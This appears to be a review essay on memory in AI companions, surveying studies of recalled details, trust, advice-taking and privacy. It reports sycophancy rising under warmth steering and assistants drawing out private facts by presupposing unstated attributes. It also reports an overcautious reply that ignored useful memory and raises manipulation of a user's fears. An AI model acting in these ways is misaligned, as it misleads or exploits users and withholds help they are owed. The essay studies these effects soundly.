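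An older experiment changed only how a chatbot referred to what people had already told it. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, had 169 people talk to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version quoted their earlier answers word for word, another paraphrased them, and a third mentioned the previous conversation only in general terms. People found the first two versions more engaging and intelligent than the third, but those who saw their own words quoted were also more worried than the third group that the chatbot was collecting too much about them.

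Yet all three versions had asked the same questions and collected the same kind of answers, so the worry, if it was real, depended on what the chatbot displayed rather than how much it held. The evidence is modest, since only one of six privacy questions showed a statistically significant effect, and flossing is not a very sensitive subject. Still, it suggests that a companion that keeps everything and says little about it may cause less concern than one that keeps the same record and quotes from it. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust based on that silence is unwarranted, because it would persist even if the company stored more.

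### Which reminders people welcome

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) asked users of AI companions about specific times a companion had remembered or forgotten something. They interviewed 14 people in two rounds, and their findings on memory come from the eight in the second round, most of whom used Chinese companion or role-play apps.

The reminders these people liked usually referred to something the person and the AI had been doing together. One woman's companion asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another user's role-play character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before, and that was enough to show the user he remembered. A third person said that when a character remembers without prompting, "it feels like he is a real person." Participants in *PAIR* (2026), a study in which people talked to an AI companion over several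 days, had similar preferences. One was pleased when it noticed a new habit of going to a café after work and called this "a very good change".

Unwelcome reminders were often as accurate as welcome ones. A companion asked "are you okay?" while its user was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days before. In a role-play scene, a character abandoned a life-or-death fight to soothe the user's remembered fear of thunder. One user said she wanted an iced drink to cool down, and her companion warned her against cold drinks because of an old preference. "He does not respect my current choice," she said. She also complained of a companion that kept returning to a painful experience despite attempts to change the subject.

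Repetition could spoil even a good detail. One user had given a character a green agate watch, and the app mentioned it so often that the watch lost its charm. Others disliked being reduced to a label. One user's companion labeled her "introverted" and treated her that way in every situation, though she is sometimes outgoing. But people also complained when a system didn't use what they had deliberately told it, so a companion that never mentions the past would disappoint them too.

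One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and thought it should remember a passing mood for no more than a week. Others preferred to inspect the stored memories and correct or delete them. Guo and colleagues point out that these wishes are compatible. A person may let a system keep a fact and take it into account without wanting the system to mention it.

Current systems are not good at such distinctions. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions unrelated to the user's interests and scored them on leaving personal details out. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without a memory, but between 38 and 78 with one, depending on the memory software. The software tended to retrieve something even when nothing was relevant, and the models then gave the retrieved notes more weight than the question. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but *PersonaMem-v3*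 (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were only about 70% accurate on a related test of restraint.

### Five checks on one memory

Guo and colleagues used their interviews to write Reconsider, a set of instructions for a model. The model treats each item in a user's history as something the reply might or might not need, and puts it through five checks in order. A strong result on one check cannot make up for failing another.

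The story about the winter when the woman was eight shows how they work.

*Validity* covers whose information this is, when it dates from and whether it is still true. The story is about her own childhood, and she has never corrected it, so it passes. But the companion must not fill gaps. If she never said how her father's illness ended, it cannot assume that he recovered.

The *permission* check is whether she would allow this use now. She told the story in a conversation about something else and set no conditions, so the answer is unclear. If she had said in the spring that she did not want to talk about it again, even a hint would fail the check, no matter how comforting the companion expected it to be.

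*Added value* is what the reply would lack without the memory. A search through stored notes might well select the story because both nights involve a hospital and no sleep, but Reconsider says explicitly that similar words or feelings are not enough. The story could still add her own experience of getting through such a night, which general sympathy cannot provide.

*Present justification* means having a reason to bring up a memory now. Guo and colleagues accept reasons such as a request to recall something, a matter that is still going on, or a constraint that affects a choice. She hasn't asked for any of her memories, and her father's hospital stay is long over, so on a strict reading the story fails this requirement.

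*Scope* limits what one can conclude from the memory. It is evidence that she once sat up all night and coped, but not that she is resilient, that she always sleeps badly when someone is ill, or that the result will be good.

The companion can then handle the memory in one of four ways. It can ignore the memory, or use it silently, perhaps by avoiding lighthearted remarks about hospitals without explaining why. It can mention the specific fact, which would be right if she had asked whether she had ever been through a night like this. Or it can ask first, when the memory might help but permission is unclear. The question must be easy to decline and must not reveal the memory, so the companion might ask whether it would help to think back to another hard night or whether she would prefer a distraction.

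A strict reading of the checks would leave the story out. A more lenient reader might count her fear as a sign that the matter is still going on, and have the companion ask first. Either way, she would not have received the message that comforted her. Reconsider would have spared her a shock but given her less comfort, and the five checks don't establish whether she would have preferred that.

Silent use is the hardest of the four options to judge. In the interviews it often worked best, as with the hand in the pocket, but that user could see what the character was doing. Someone who can't tell that an old note is shaping the replies won't know to correct it. One participant in the Reflective Layer study found visible recommendations less intrusive than a system that changes how it talks to you, which they said is "when it gets creepy." Guo and colleagues accept that implicit use is still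 use, and they hold that forbidding a topic also forbids its silent influence. But Reconsider can't enforce this, because the instructions and the forbidden memory go to the same model, which may or may not follow the instructions.

### Whether the checks improve replies

To test Reconsider, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 short scenarios, each with some background on a user and a new message. Five models answered every scenario twice, once with the full instructions and once with a few basic rules, such as not inventing history, which gave 400 pairs of replies. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, then compared the replies in each pair without knowing which set of instructions each reply came from.

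GPT-6 Pro rated the Reconsider reply better in 36.5% of pairs and the basic reply better in 21.3%, a net margin of about 15 percentage points for Reconsider. It rated the remaining pairs as ties. In Fable 5.1's ratings, the margin was about 23 points. The gain depended heavily on which model wrote the replies.

| Model writing the replies | Net margin, judged by GPT-6 Pro | Net margin, judged by Fable 5.1 |
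|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +41 | +35 |
| Gemini | +21 | +39 |
| Grok | +18 | +18 |
| GPT | −6 | +18 |
| Claude | +3 | +5 |
| All five | +15 | +23 |

The gains for DeepSeek and Gemini are too large to attribute to the choice of scenarios, by either judge's scores. GPT and Claude showed no clear gain, since the judges disagreed about GPT and neither found much difference for Claude.

One of the successes resembles the karaoke complaint. A user who had been anxious about an exam for two weeks and had lost sleep over it wrote that it had gone well and asked for help planning a celebration. With the basic rules, DeepSeek suggested setting aside "the exam, the sleeplessness" and the worries about failing, and so brought up all three. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

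The instructions could also make a model too cautious. Another user, who had earlier discussed a delayed project and a lease renewal, wrote that "that thing" was disturbing their sleep. With the basic rules, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it could not guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the reply that used the memory.

Guo and colleagues do not claim that people prefer Reconsider, and their results would not support that claim. No users rated the replies. Instead, two language models judged them from the user's point of view, and when both picked a winner, they agreed only 68% of the time. Each judge also tended to give its own maker's models higher scores than the other judge did. The same team wrote the scenarios and the instructions from the same eight interviews, so the test favoured the problems Reconsider was designed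 to solve.

Much of the benefit may come from the full instructions' general advice on how to hold a good conversation, rather than from the five checks. In a follow-up with DeepSeek and Claude, Guo and colleagues compared the full version with one that kept the general advice but dropped everything specific to memory. DeepSeek's margin fell from 41 and 35 points in the earlier comparison to 10 and 9. The two comparisons are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of DeepSeek's improvement came from the general advice.

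Guo and colleagues plan to have experienced users of AI companions rate all 400 pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead starts by collecting users' preferences among replies that draw on memory in different ways, then uses them to train a model that scores such replies.

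## Five days of advice from a model that remembers

Someone who has used an AI companion for a year has told it a great deal and has also grown used to it. If she feels close to it, researchers can't tell from an interview whether this is because it knows her or because they have talked every day. To separate the two, researchers have to give some people an adviser that knows about them and others the same adviser without that knowledge.

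Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, ran a trial of this kind. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included their ideal relationship, a person who drains their energy, a time someone had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

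### What the chatbot knew

Before the first session, everyone filled in a long survey about their personality, values, politics, health, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the control group, the chatbot started each day with no information about the person. In the memory group, the chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the person's survey answers.

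The team assigned people to groups at random, and everyone answered the same survey and discussed the same topics, so any difference between the groups should not be due to practice with chatbots or a week of thinking about relationships. The team also preregistered the trial, committing in advance to its main questions and analyses.

The researchers told the chatbot to use personal information subtly and not to mention that it had a summary or a survey. If someone liked quiet places, it could suggest the library as a good, quiet place to study without mentioning the preference. This is close to what Guo and colleagues call silent use, and unlike the message about the hospital winter. Even so, both personalised groups were much more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed to know them. The effect size d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.67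 for the memory group and 0.79 for the survey group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### Closeness grew in every group

After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last, at much the same rate in all three groups. The five-day averages were 4.16 for the control group, 4.18 for the memory group and 4.22 for the survey group. Participants also found the chatbot more competent and useful as the week went on, whether or not it knew anything about them.

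Given the margin of error, personalisation could have added about 0.3 points of closeness, half the rise over the five days, without the trial detecting it. A larger effect is unlikely. Familiarity is the obvious explanation for the rise, but the topics also moved from an abstract ideal to an old hurt, which may have made the conversations more personal anyway.

| Difference from the control group (d) | Memory | Survey | Statistically significant |
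|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed to know the participant | 0.67 | 0.79 | both |
| Closeness, five-day average | 0.03 | 0.08 | neither |
| Would act on its advice, day one | −0.35 | −0.41 | both |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 | neither |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17 | 0.10 | memory only |
| Chatbot seemed creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 | neither |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 | neither |
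| Acceptable to seek advice from AI | −0.23 | −0.16 | both |
| Acceptable to share intimate facts with AI | −0.09 | −0.11 | neither |

### Why people were less willing to take its advice

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would act on that day's advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to do so than the control group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey. The d values of −0.35 and −0.41 exaggerate these gaps because Akbulut and colleagues divide by how much one person's ratings vary from day to day. Measured against the full spread of ratings across people, both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation.

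Willingness rose in every group over the week. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had narrowed by about half. The memory group's gap had also narrowed, but that change could easily be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were put off by a chatbot that seemed to know them before they had built up any rapport. This could be true of the survey group but not of the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier sessions to remember on the first day. According to a footnote in the paper, the memory group's chatbot had the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's. These said that the user's personal context was available and that, with so much known about the user, very few replies should be generic. A chatbot with those instructions and no information might well presume too much, though the paper doesn't report what it said. The personalised prompts also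 include a rule about matching the user's tone and avoiding dramatic language. The printed control prompt lacks this rule, although the team says it made the correction in all groups.

The first day therefore happened to test the effect of the information alone. The memory and survey groups had nearly identical instructions, but only the survey group's chatbot had information about its users. The two groups' willingness to take advice differed by just 0.05 points, so most of the early reluctance probably came from the instructions. A fourth group, with the instructions but no information all week, would have separated the two effects. Without one, later differences from the control group could also come from either the instructions or the information.

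Another trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), found that people were slightly more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it had their personal information. It recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those whose chatbot had their personal details said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot did not. The difference was barely statistically significant, but participants were reporting what they had done, which is better evidence than what they expected to do. The chatbot also had each person's answers to questions about the subject they had chosen, whereas DeepMind's profiles covered everything from diet to moral values. Personal information may help only when it is relevant to the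 problem.

### Good and bad suggestions

The DeepMind trial ended with a test of over-reliance, to see whether participants would accept bad advice. They listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, expecting to earn ten cents for each valid one. They could open a panel of ready-made suggestions from an AI assistant, but the researchers considered half of them impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

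Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, such as resetting a router, by about half a suggestion on average. The team had not preregistered that comparison or corrected for the number of comparisons it made, so the difference may be a fluke. If it is real, it is good news, because people accepted more good suggestions without accepting more bad ones.

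However, the test was mild. The suggestions were the same for everyone and had nothing to do with relationships, the only subject on which the chatbot had shown knowledge of the person. Some of the "impossible" uses are also arguably possible. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle.

### Creepiness and other people's advice

The best reading of the results is that subtle personalisation did not make the chatbot noticeably creepier. The memory group rated it slightly less creepy than the control group did, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.15). Adjusting for how often people used other chatbots lowered the p-value to 0.098, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported comparisons don't support the claim in the main chart's caption that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy, or its suggestion that the survey may have increased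 regret about sharing information.

By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert such as a therapist. Akbulut and colleagues report that the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people, while the survey group had not. The survey group was more comfortable than the control group with asking experts (d = 0.29), and the difference for friends narrowly missed statistical significance. Their explanation is that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so more easily replaces one. But the survey group felt just as close to its chatbot as the memory group did, which counts against this explanation.

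It is also unclear whether the chatbot caused the decline, because the trial had no group that went without AI. Five days of dwelling on difficult relationships could by itself make people warier of others. The question about AI changed too. Before the trial it asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and afterwards it asked about the one the participant had been using all week.

The same gap affects the largest shift in attitudes. Participants' agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with AI rose by 0.74 points on average, and personalisation made no detectable difference. People who have just been paid to do something for a week may well come to see it as normal. Both personalised groups ended up less approving of seeking advice from AI than the control group. Nobody had predicted that, and the instructions could again be the reason.

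### A warm manner matters more than memory

A longer British trial varied the AI's memory and its manner separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some had a model that remembered earlier conversations. The researchers also used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity as it writes, to set how strongly each model sought a relationship. The models ranged from cold and formal to ones that joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves as a friend might.

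Participants could easily tell whether their model had a memory. They gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without when asked whether it seemed to remember them. But memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model. Memory moved them 3 points out of 100 towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

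The relationship-seeking models shifted those two ratings by 14 and 11 points compared with the cold ones. They also made people feel 10 points better understood and 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Even among people whose model had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised, so an AI can seem to know someone without remembering anything about them.

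In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants likewise felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, even though the researchers erased its history after every conversation. Conversely, users of a stress-management chatbot in *MEM-STRESS* (2026) found it more personal when it remembered data from a wearable device, but rated its recommendations about the same.

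The best evidence that memory increases trust comes from a study of a robot. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 people, mostly students, for their names and five preferences, such as a favourite comfort food. A week later, each person watched two videos of a robot head. It suggested ordering pizza in one video, while in the other it used the person's own answers, for example by suggesting ramen and adding, "You mentioned it's your go-to comfort meal." People rated the robot as more trustworthy (d = 0.62) and warmer (d = 0.56) when it recalled their preferences, and no more disturbing.

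These effects are much larger than those in either of the longer trials, probably partly because everyone saw both versions, which made the contrast hard to miss, and nobody talked to the robot. But the robot also said openly what it remembered, whereas DeepMind's chatbot had instructions to be discreet. People may give an AI credit for remembering only when it mentions the memory, at least when the memory is harmless, such as a taste for ramen.

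### What five paid days can show

Each participant in the DeepMind trial talked to the chatbot for at most about 100 minutes in total. The woman waiting for her biopsy result had forgotten telling her companion about the hospital winter, but few people forget what they told a chatbot a few days earlier. The trial therefore could not reproduce her situation, in which a companion remembers more of a person's disclosures than the person does. It also gave the chatbot only facts that participants had stated, and no inferences about them. Participants earned $20 an hour to discuss assigned topics, whereas people who keep a companion for years do so by choice.

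The first week may also be a poor guide to later ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Across all the models, sadness at parting grew by about 2 points a week, while the feeling of being understood fell by nearly as much. The researchers first measured these two feelings at the end of the first week, about when the DeepMind trial stopped. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the feeling of being understood rose over three weeks, so even the direction of change is unsettled. Their study leaves open what happens over months or years.

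Some evidence supports the use of short studies. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their ratings of it began to converge with their ratings of their own companions. But people's views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, so they may have transferred an existing attitude to it. The convergence suggests that people can form impressions of a chatbot quickly, but not that a month of use has the same effects as years.

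For now, the trials give good evidence that a few weeks of being remembered add little to closeness, but much less evidence about a companion that someone has used through an illness or a divorce.

### Feeling known and having reason to trust

Participants in the DeepMind trial answered questions about closeness, competence and willingness to act on advice, but none about whether they trusted the chatbot or the company behind it. Those three qualities are part of what people mean by trust, but a bad adviser could still score high on all of them. Guo and colleagues likewise warn against treating attachment or engagement as a sufficient measure of a companion's value.

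In the British trial, people felt better understood by the relationship-seeking models but did not find them more helpful. They also had less reason to rely on these models' judgement. In separate tests, the same steering made the model far more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, a slightly wider range than participants experienced.

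The fact that people follow advice doesn't prove it is good, either. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

To apply Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust here, researchers would have to secretly give some participants worse advice, from a model with or without memory, and measure whether being remembered made them slower to notice. The paperclip task came closest, since half of its suggestions were meant to be bad, but people could judge uses for a paperclip without needing to trust the advice.

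## How an assistant's memory draws out more private facts

The woman waiting for her biopsy result didn't expect her companion to remember what she told it about the hospital winter. Now that she knows it did, she might become more guarded or tell it more. The trials by Akbulut, Kirk and their colleagues mostly measured how people felt about a chatbot that remembered them. What people then tell the chatbot also matters, because each new private fact adds to the record the company holds.

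### Why people confide in machines

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, holds that relationships deepen as people tell each other about more areas of their lives and more intimate matters. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains that people usually begin with superficial facts, and that painful emotions such as fear lie deepest. Disclosure also tends to be mutual, because someone who hears a confidence feels some pressure to share something similarly intimate.

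Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could create pressure to confide in it by disclosing things about itself. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan used a chatbot to keep a diary and answer sensitive questions, such as ones about abuse. One group did nothing else. Two other groups also made small talk with the chatbot, which told one group superficial things about itself and the other group deeper thoughts and feelings. In the first week, all three groups' answers to the sensitive questions were about equally revealing. After that, both groups that made small talk disclosed more feelings than the group that didn't. One student who had heard the deeper disclosures felt responsible for answering seriously in return.

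This only partly supports reciprocity. The first group had no small talk, and chatting alone may have put the others at ease. Students who heard deeper disclosures wrote longer answers than those who heard superficial ones, but did not reveal significantly more about their feelings. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* also cites a study in which a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

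People may confide in a chatbot even if it says nothing about itself. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* points out that people often keep their troubles from others because they worry about being judged or being a burden, and a machine seems to remove both worries. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* reports that Lucas and colleagues found people more willing to share personal information with an agent operated by a machine than with one operated by a human. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes how Sundar and colleagues trace such openness partly to a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines handle information more securely than people do. The rule is sound when the worry is gossip among mutual friends, but it is a poor guide to what the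 company behind the chatbot might do.

*Replika in the Metaverse* summarises an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 98 people used an online chat platform, some believing they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Both groups benefited equally, and talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. Trained people wrote all the replies, so the experiment isolates the effect of believing that one is talking to a machine. It doesn't measure how well real chatbots respond.

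### What people tell AI and keep from others

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey by Elon University researchers of 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, a broad group that includes people who use it only to amuse themselves. Even so, 39% said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. Only 31% had "a lot" of trust or "complete" trust that their conversations were private, so at least a fifth of those who had shared such things lacked that trust.

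DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026) reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and its question also covers things people would simply never mention to a colleague.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center published written answers that range from a plumbing mishap hidden from a landlord to miscarriages and sexual abuse. One person with bipolar disorder told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but not their family, who would worry, or their therapist, who might force them into hospital. Other respondents were less forthcoming with the survey. One asked, "If I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?"

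Some of the answers connect telling an AI private things with being known by it. One respondent had told an AI about embarrassing things from childhood to get it "to understand me better". The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that another, asked whether AI was a friend, wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am". By Jacovi and colleagues' test, that is a weak reason for trust, because a company that misused the information would know the respondent just as well.

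For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, who described the same process happening over time. One started by sharing "basic things" and shared more after realising that the companion "had more abilities". Several said that its memory, emotional tone and constant presence made the relationship feel meaningful, and four shared more than they had intended because they felt seen or heard.

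Four users gave fake names, four would not share photographs, and others withheld their full names or social security numbers. One described the secrets he shared as "medium range". These precautions make it harder to trace a conversation to a person, but they do little to stop a model from inferring a user's age, job or income from ordinary remarks.

Unlike interviews such as these, a simulation can separate the effect of a companion's memory from the effects of its friendly manner and of time. It can put the same user through the same series of requests with and without memory.

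### The same user with and without memory

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) ran such a simulation in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They built 300 user profiles, each from one anonymous respondent's answers to a US Census Bureau survey. Each profile contained 24 attributes, including age, location, occupation, income, marital status, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant and brought a practical request to every session, which lasted at most ten exchanges. Four models took turns as the assistant: two from OpenAI, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from DeepSeek.

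After each session, the assistant wrote a summary of what the user had said. In the memory setting, it received all its summaries at the start of the next session. In the other setting, it received none, but the researchers still kept them. Every five sessions, the assistant's model read the full record and guessed all 24 attributes. The users made the same requests in both settings, so any systematic difference between the two records had to come from memory changing the conversations.

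Kaneko and colleagues define leakage as the weighted share of attributes that the model guesses correctly from the record, averaged over users:

Leakage = (1/N) Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · cₚₐ

Here N is the number of users, and cₚₐ is 1 if the guess about attribute a of user p is correct and 0 if it is wrong or the model outputs "undetermined". The weights wₐ add up to 1, and attributes that overlap with others, such as personal and household income, get smaller weights. If all the weights were equal, 14 correct guesses out of 24 would mean 58% leakage.

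After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without it. Neither figure means much alone, because a model could often be right by always picking the most common answer. The six-point difference amounts to one or two extra attributes per user. It ranged from five to eight points across the four assistants and was generally still growing when the simulation stopped. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the same records, the average difference was nearly eight points.

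Users in the memory setting wrote less because they had less to explain to the assistant, so the record without memory could reveal more for up to half of the run. The record with memory later revealed more because of what users said rather than how much they wrote.

An assistant can also reveal facts in a user's record without stating them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants write to hotels and coworkers on a user's behalf. Three of the models almost never named a sensitive condition, but even from their messages, another model could infer it in 16% to 25% of cases.

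### How a hint becomes a recorded fact

In one example from the simulation, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the assistant recorded this in its summary. In a later session, the assistant treated the shift work as known. The user confirmed it and added a new detail, which went into the next summary.

The same could happen to the woman with the biopsy. Suppose she asks her companion in the spring how to find a cheap clinic, and its summary includes the question. The question only hints that she is uninsured, since insured people also look for cheap clinics. In the autumn she asks what to find out before the biopsy, and the companion suggests getting the price in advance, "since you'll be paying for this yourself". She replies that yes, she lost her insurance when she changed jobs in June. The next summary records that she has been uninsured since June and has a new job, though the companion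 never asked about either and she never decided to tell it.

The simulated users disclosed more in just this part of the conversation, after the assistant had replied.

| Share of users' messages that revealed the exact value of an attribute | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| First session, when there is nothing to remember | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Opening messages of later sessions | 21.2% | 20.5% |
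| Later messages in those sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |

With memory, 38.1% of the assistant's replies carried forward a detail about the user from an earlier session, by stating it, asking the user to confirm it or assuming it. Without memory, assistants asked more open questions and made more baseless guesses. In most of the additional disclosures with memory, users confirmed something the assistant had brought up. These disclosures also mainly concerned attributes the user had already hinted at. Users stated such attributes for the first time about twice as often with memory (1.5 versus 0.7 times per 100 messages), but memory made little difference for attributes they had never hinted at.

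To test whether these replies cause the disclosures, Kaneko and colleagues removed every mention of a personal attribute from single replies and regenerated the user's next message. The share of next messages that stated an attribute fell from 20.3% to 16.8%. Rewriting the reply without any memory lowered the share only slightly further, to 15.9%.

They then removed all mentions of some randomly chosen attributes for ten sessions. Users revealed 37 per 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 per 1,000 of those left alone. That reduction was 2.3 times as large as the single-reply results predicted, probably because a fact that never enters the record gives the assistant nothing to bring up later.

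For a third group of attributes, the researchers removed open references and confirmation questions but kept the assistant's unstated assumptions, and the figure fell only to 50. An assistant that tailors its replies without mentioning what it knows, as DeepMind's chatbot was instructed to do, would therefore probably still draw out a good deal of private information.

### Why correcting or refusing also reveals something

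Suppose the companion guessed wrong, and the woman does have insurance. If she replies that she is on her husband's plan, she reveals that she is both insured and married. If she ignores the mistake, the companion may record it as fact. In the simulation, users corrected 31% of the wrong details that an assistant carried forward from earlier sessions. When they neither corrected a wrong detail nor refused to discuss it, the assistant's next summary recorded it as true 65% of the time, although it had been told to record only what the user had said. Such mistakes were rare, occurring in 3% of replies.

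She could also decline to discuss her insurance. Kaneko and colleagues ran a version of the simulation in which users had instructions not to state any of their attributes. When insurance came up, uninsured users refused to discuss it 21% of the time and insured users only 7% of the time, so a refusal was itself a clue. After a refusal, the accuracy of the model's next guess rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users and fell from 90% to 71% for insured users. The woman's refusal would therefore make the companion more likely to conclude that she is uninsured, whether or not she is. However, these figures are correlations, because the simulated users chose when to refuse, and the refusals reflect Claude's idea of what is sensitive.

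Kaneko and colleagues conclude that users cannot leave the loop on their own. This is convincing for an honest user who keeps memory on, but real people have other options. The simulated users were told never to contradict their profiles, so they could not lie the way Chiu and Foote's interviewees did about their names. They also could not delete a note or open a temporary chat, though Jarin and colleagues found in an audit that deletion doesn't always work.

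### Eight real users

The larger doubt is that Claude played the users, and real people may behave differently. The results held when a model from another company, Mistral, played the users instead, but the two models may share habits, such as readily agreeing with whatever the assistant assumes. The results also held with memory software that updates old notes or retrieves only relevant ones.

In a small pilot, eight people each held 30 conversations with a DeepSeek assistant about their own lives. Its memory alternated between five sessions on and five sessions off. The researchers told participants not to state any of eight basic attributes, such as age, occupation or marital status, and the model tried to infer them from its summaries.

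By the end, it had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. Across all participants, the first correct guess came during a session with memory 31 times and during one without it seven times, and each person had more first correct guesses in sessions with memory. For seven of the eight people, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

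Although participants were told to hide certain facts, they confirmed 11% of the assistant's references and assumptions and left 80% uncorrected. Simulated users under a similar restriction confirmed only 2%, partly because the simulation blocked messages that stated an attribute. The pilot therefore gives no sign that the simulation exaggerates how readily people confirm an assumption. But eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and they were trying to hide facts that most users would mention freely.

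Neither study involved companionship. The simulated users' requests were for practical help, and the attributes were the kind people give on a census form. Someone attached to a companion might confirm more of its assumptions, or might guard some subjects more carefully. The DeepMind trial found that personalisation did not change how acceptable such sharing seemed, but people can tell a companion more without changing their minds about what is acceptable.

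### Telling the assistant to assume less

Kaneko and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to instruct the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raises it in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred. They compared this with software that removes identifying clues from text, applied either to users' messages or to the stored summaries. A language model rated the replies for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they fitted and built on earlier conversations.

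| Average of two assistants | Leakage | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, users' messages anonymised | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, stored summaries anonymised | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, instruction not to assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction reduced leakage to the level without memory. It left helpfulness about the same but removed roughly a quarter of the gain in coherence. Anonymising text reduced leakage further but lost most of that gain, because the assistant could no longer build on the removed details. When Mistral simulated the users, the instruction also made replies slightly less helpful with two of the three kinds of memory. The instruction's protection was less certain against one stronger model, Kimi K3, whose guesses from one assistant's records did not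 become significantly less accurate.

The instruction would suit a general assistant better than a companion. It would stop the companion from assuming that the woman has no insurance, but not from bringing up the hospital winter, because childhood memories are not among the 24 listed attributes. A provider could add illness and family history to the list, but those may be the subjects a lonely or frightened person most wants her companion to remember. Ratings of practical advice are a poor measure of what she would lose.

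## Telling reassurance from manipulation

The memories a frightened person most wants her companion to keep are often the ones that would make it easiest to exploit her fears. A companion that knows about a childhood loss can choose comfort that suits her, but it can also find the remark most likely to stop her from putting the phone down. Most people would call that remark manipulation, but philosophers disagree about why, and their disagreement affects how to judge replies a user might well receive.

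### Three replies to one worry

Suppose Ruth writes to her AI companion at eleven at night, as she is going to bed. She shouted at her six-year-old son over a lost shoe, then apologised and read to him until he fell asleep. She thinks she is failing as a mother. In the spring, she told the companion that her own mother had left when Ruth was seven.

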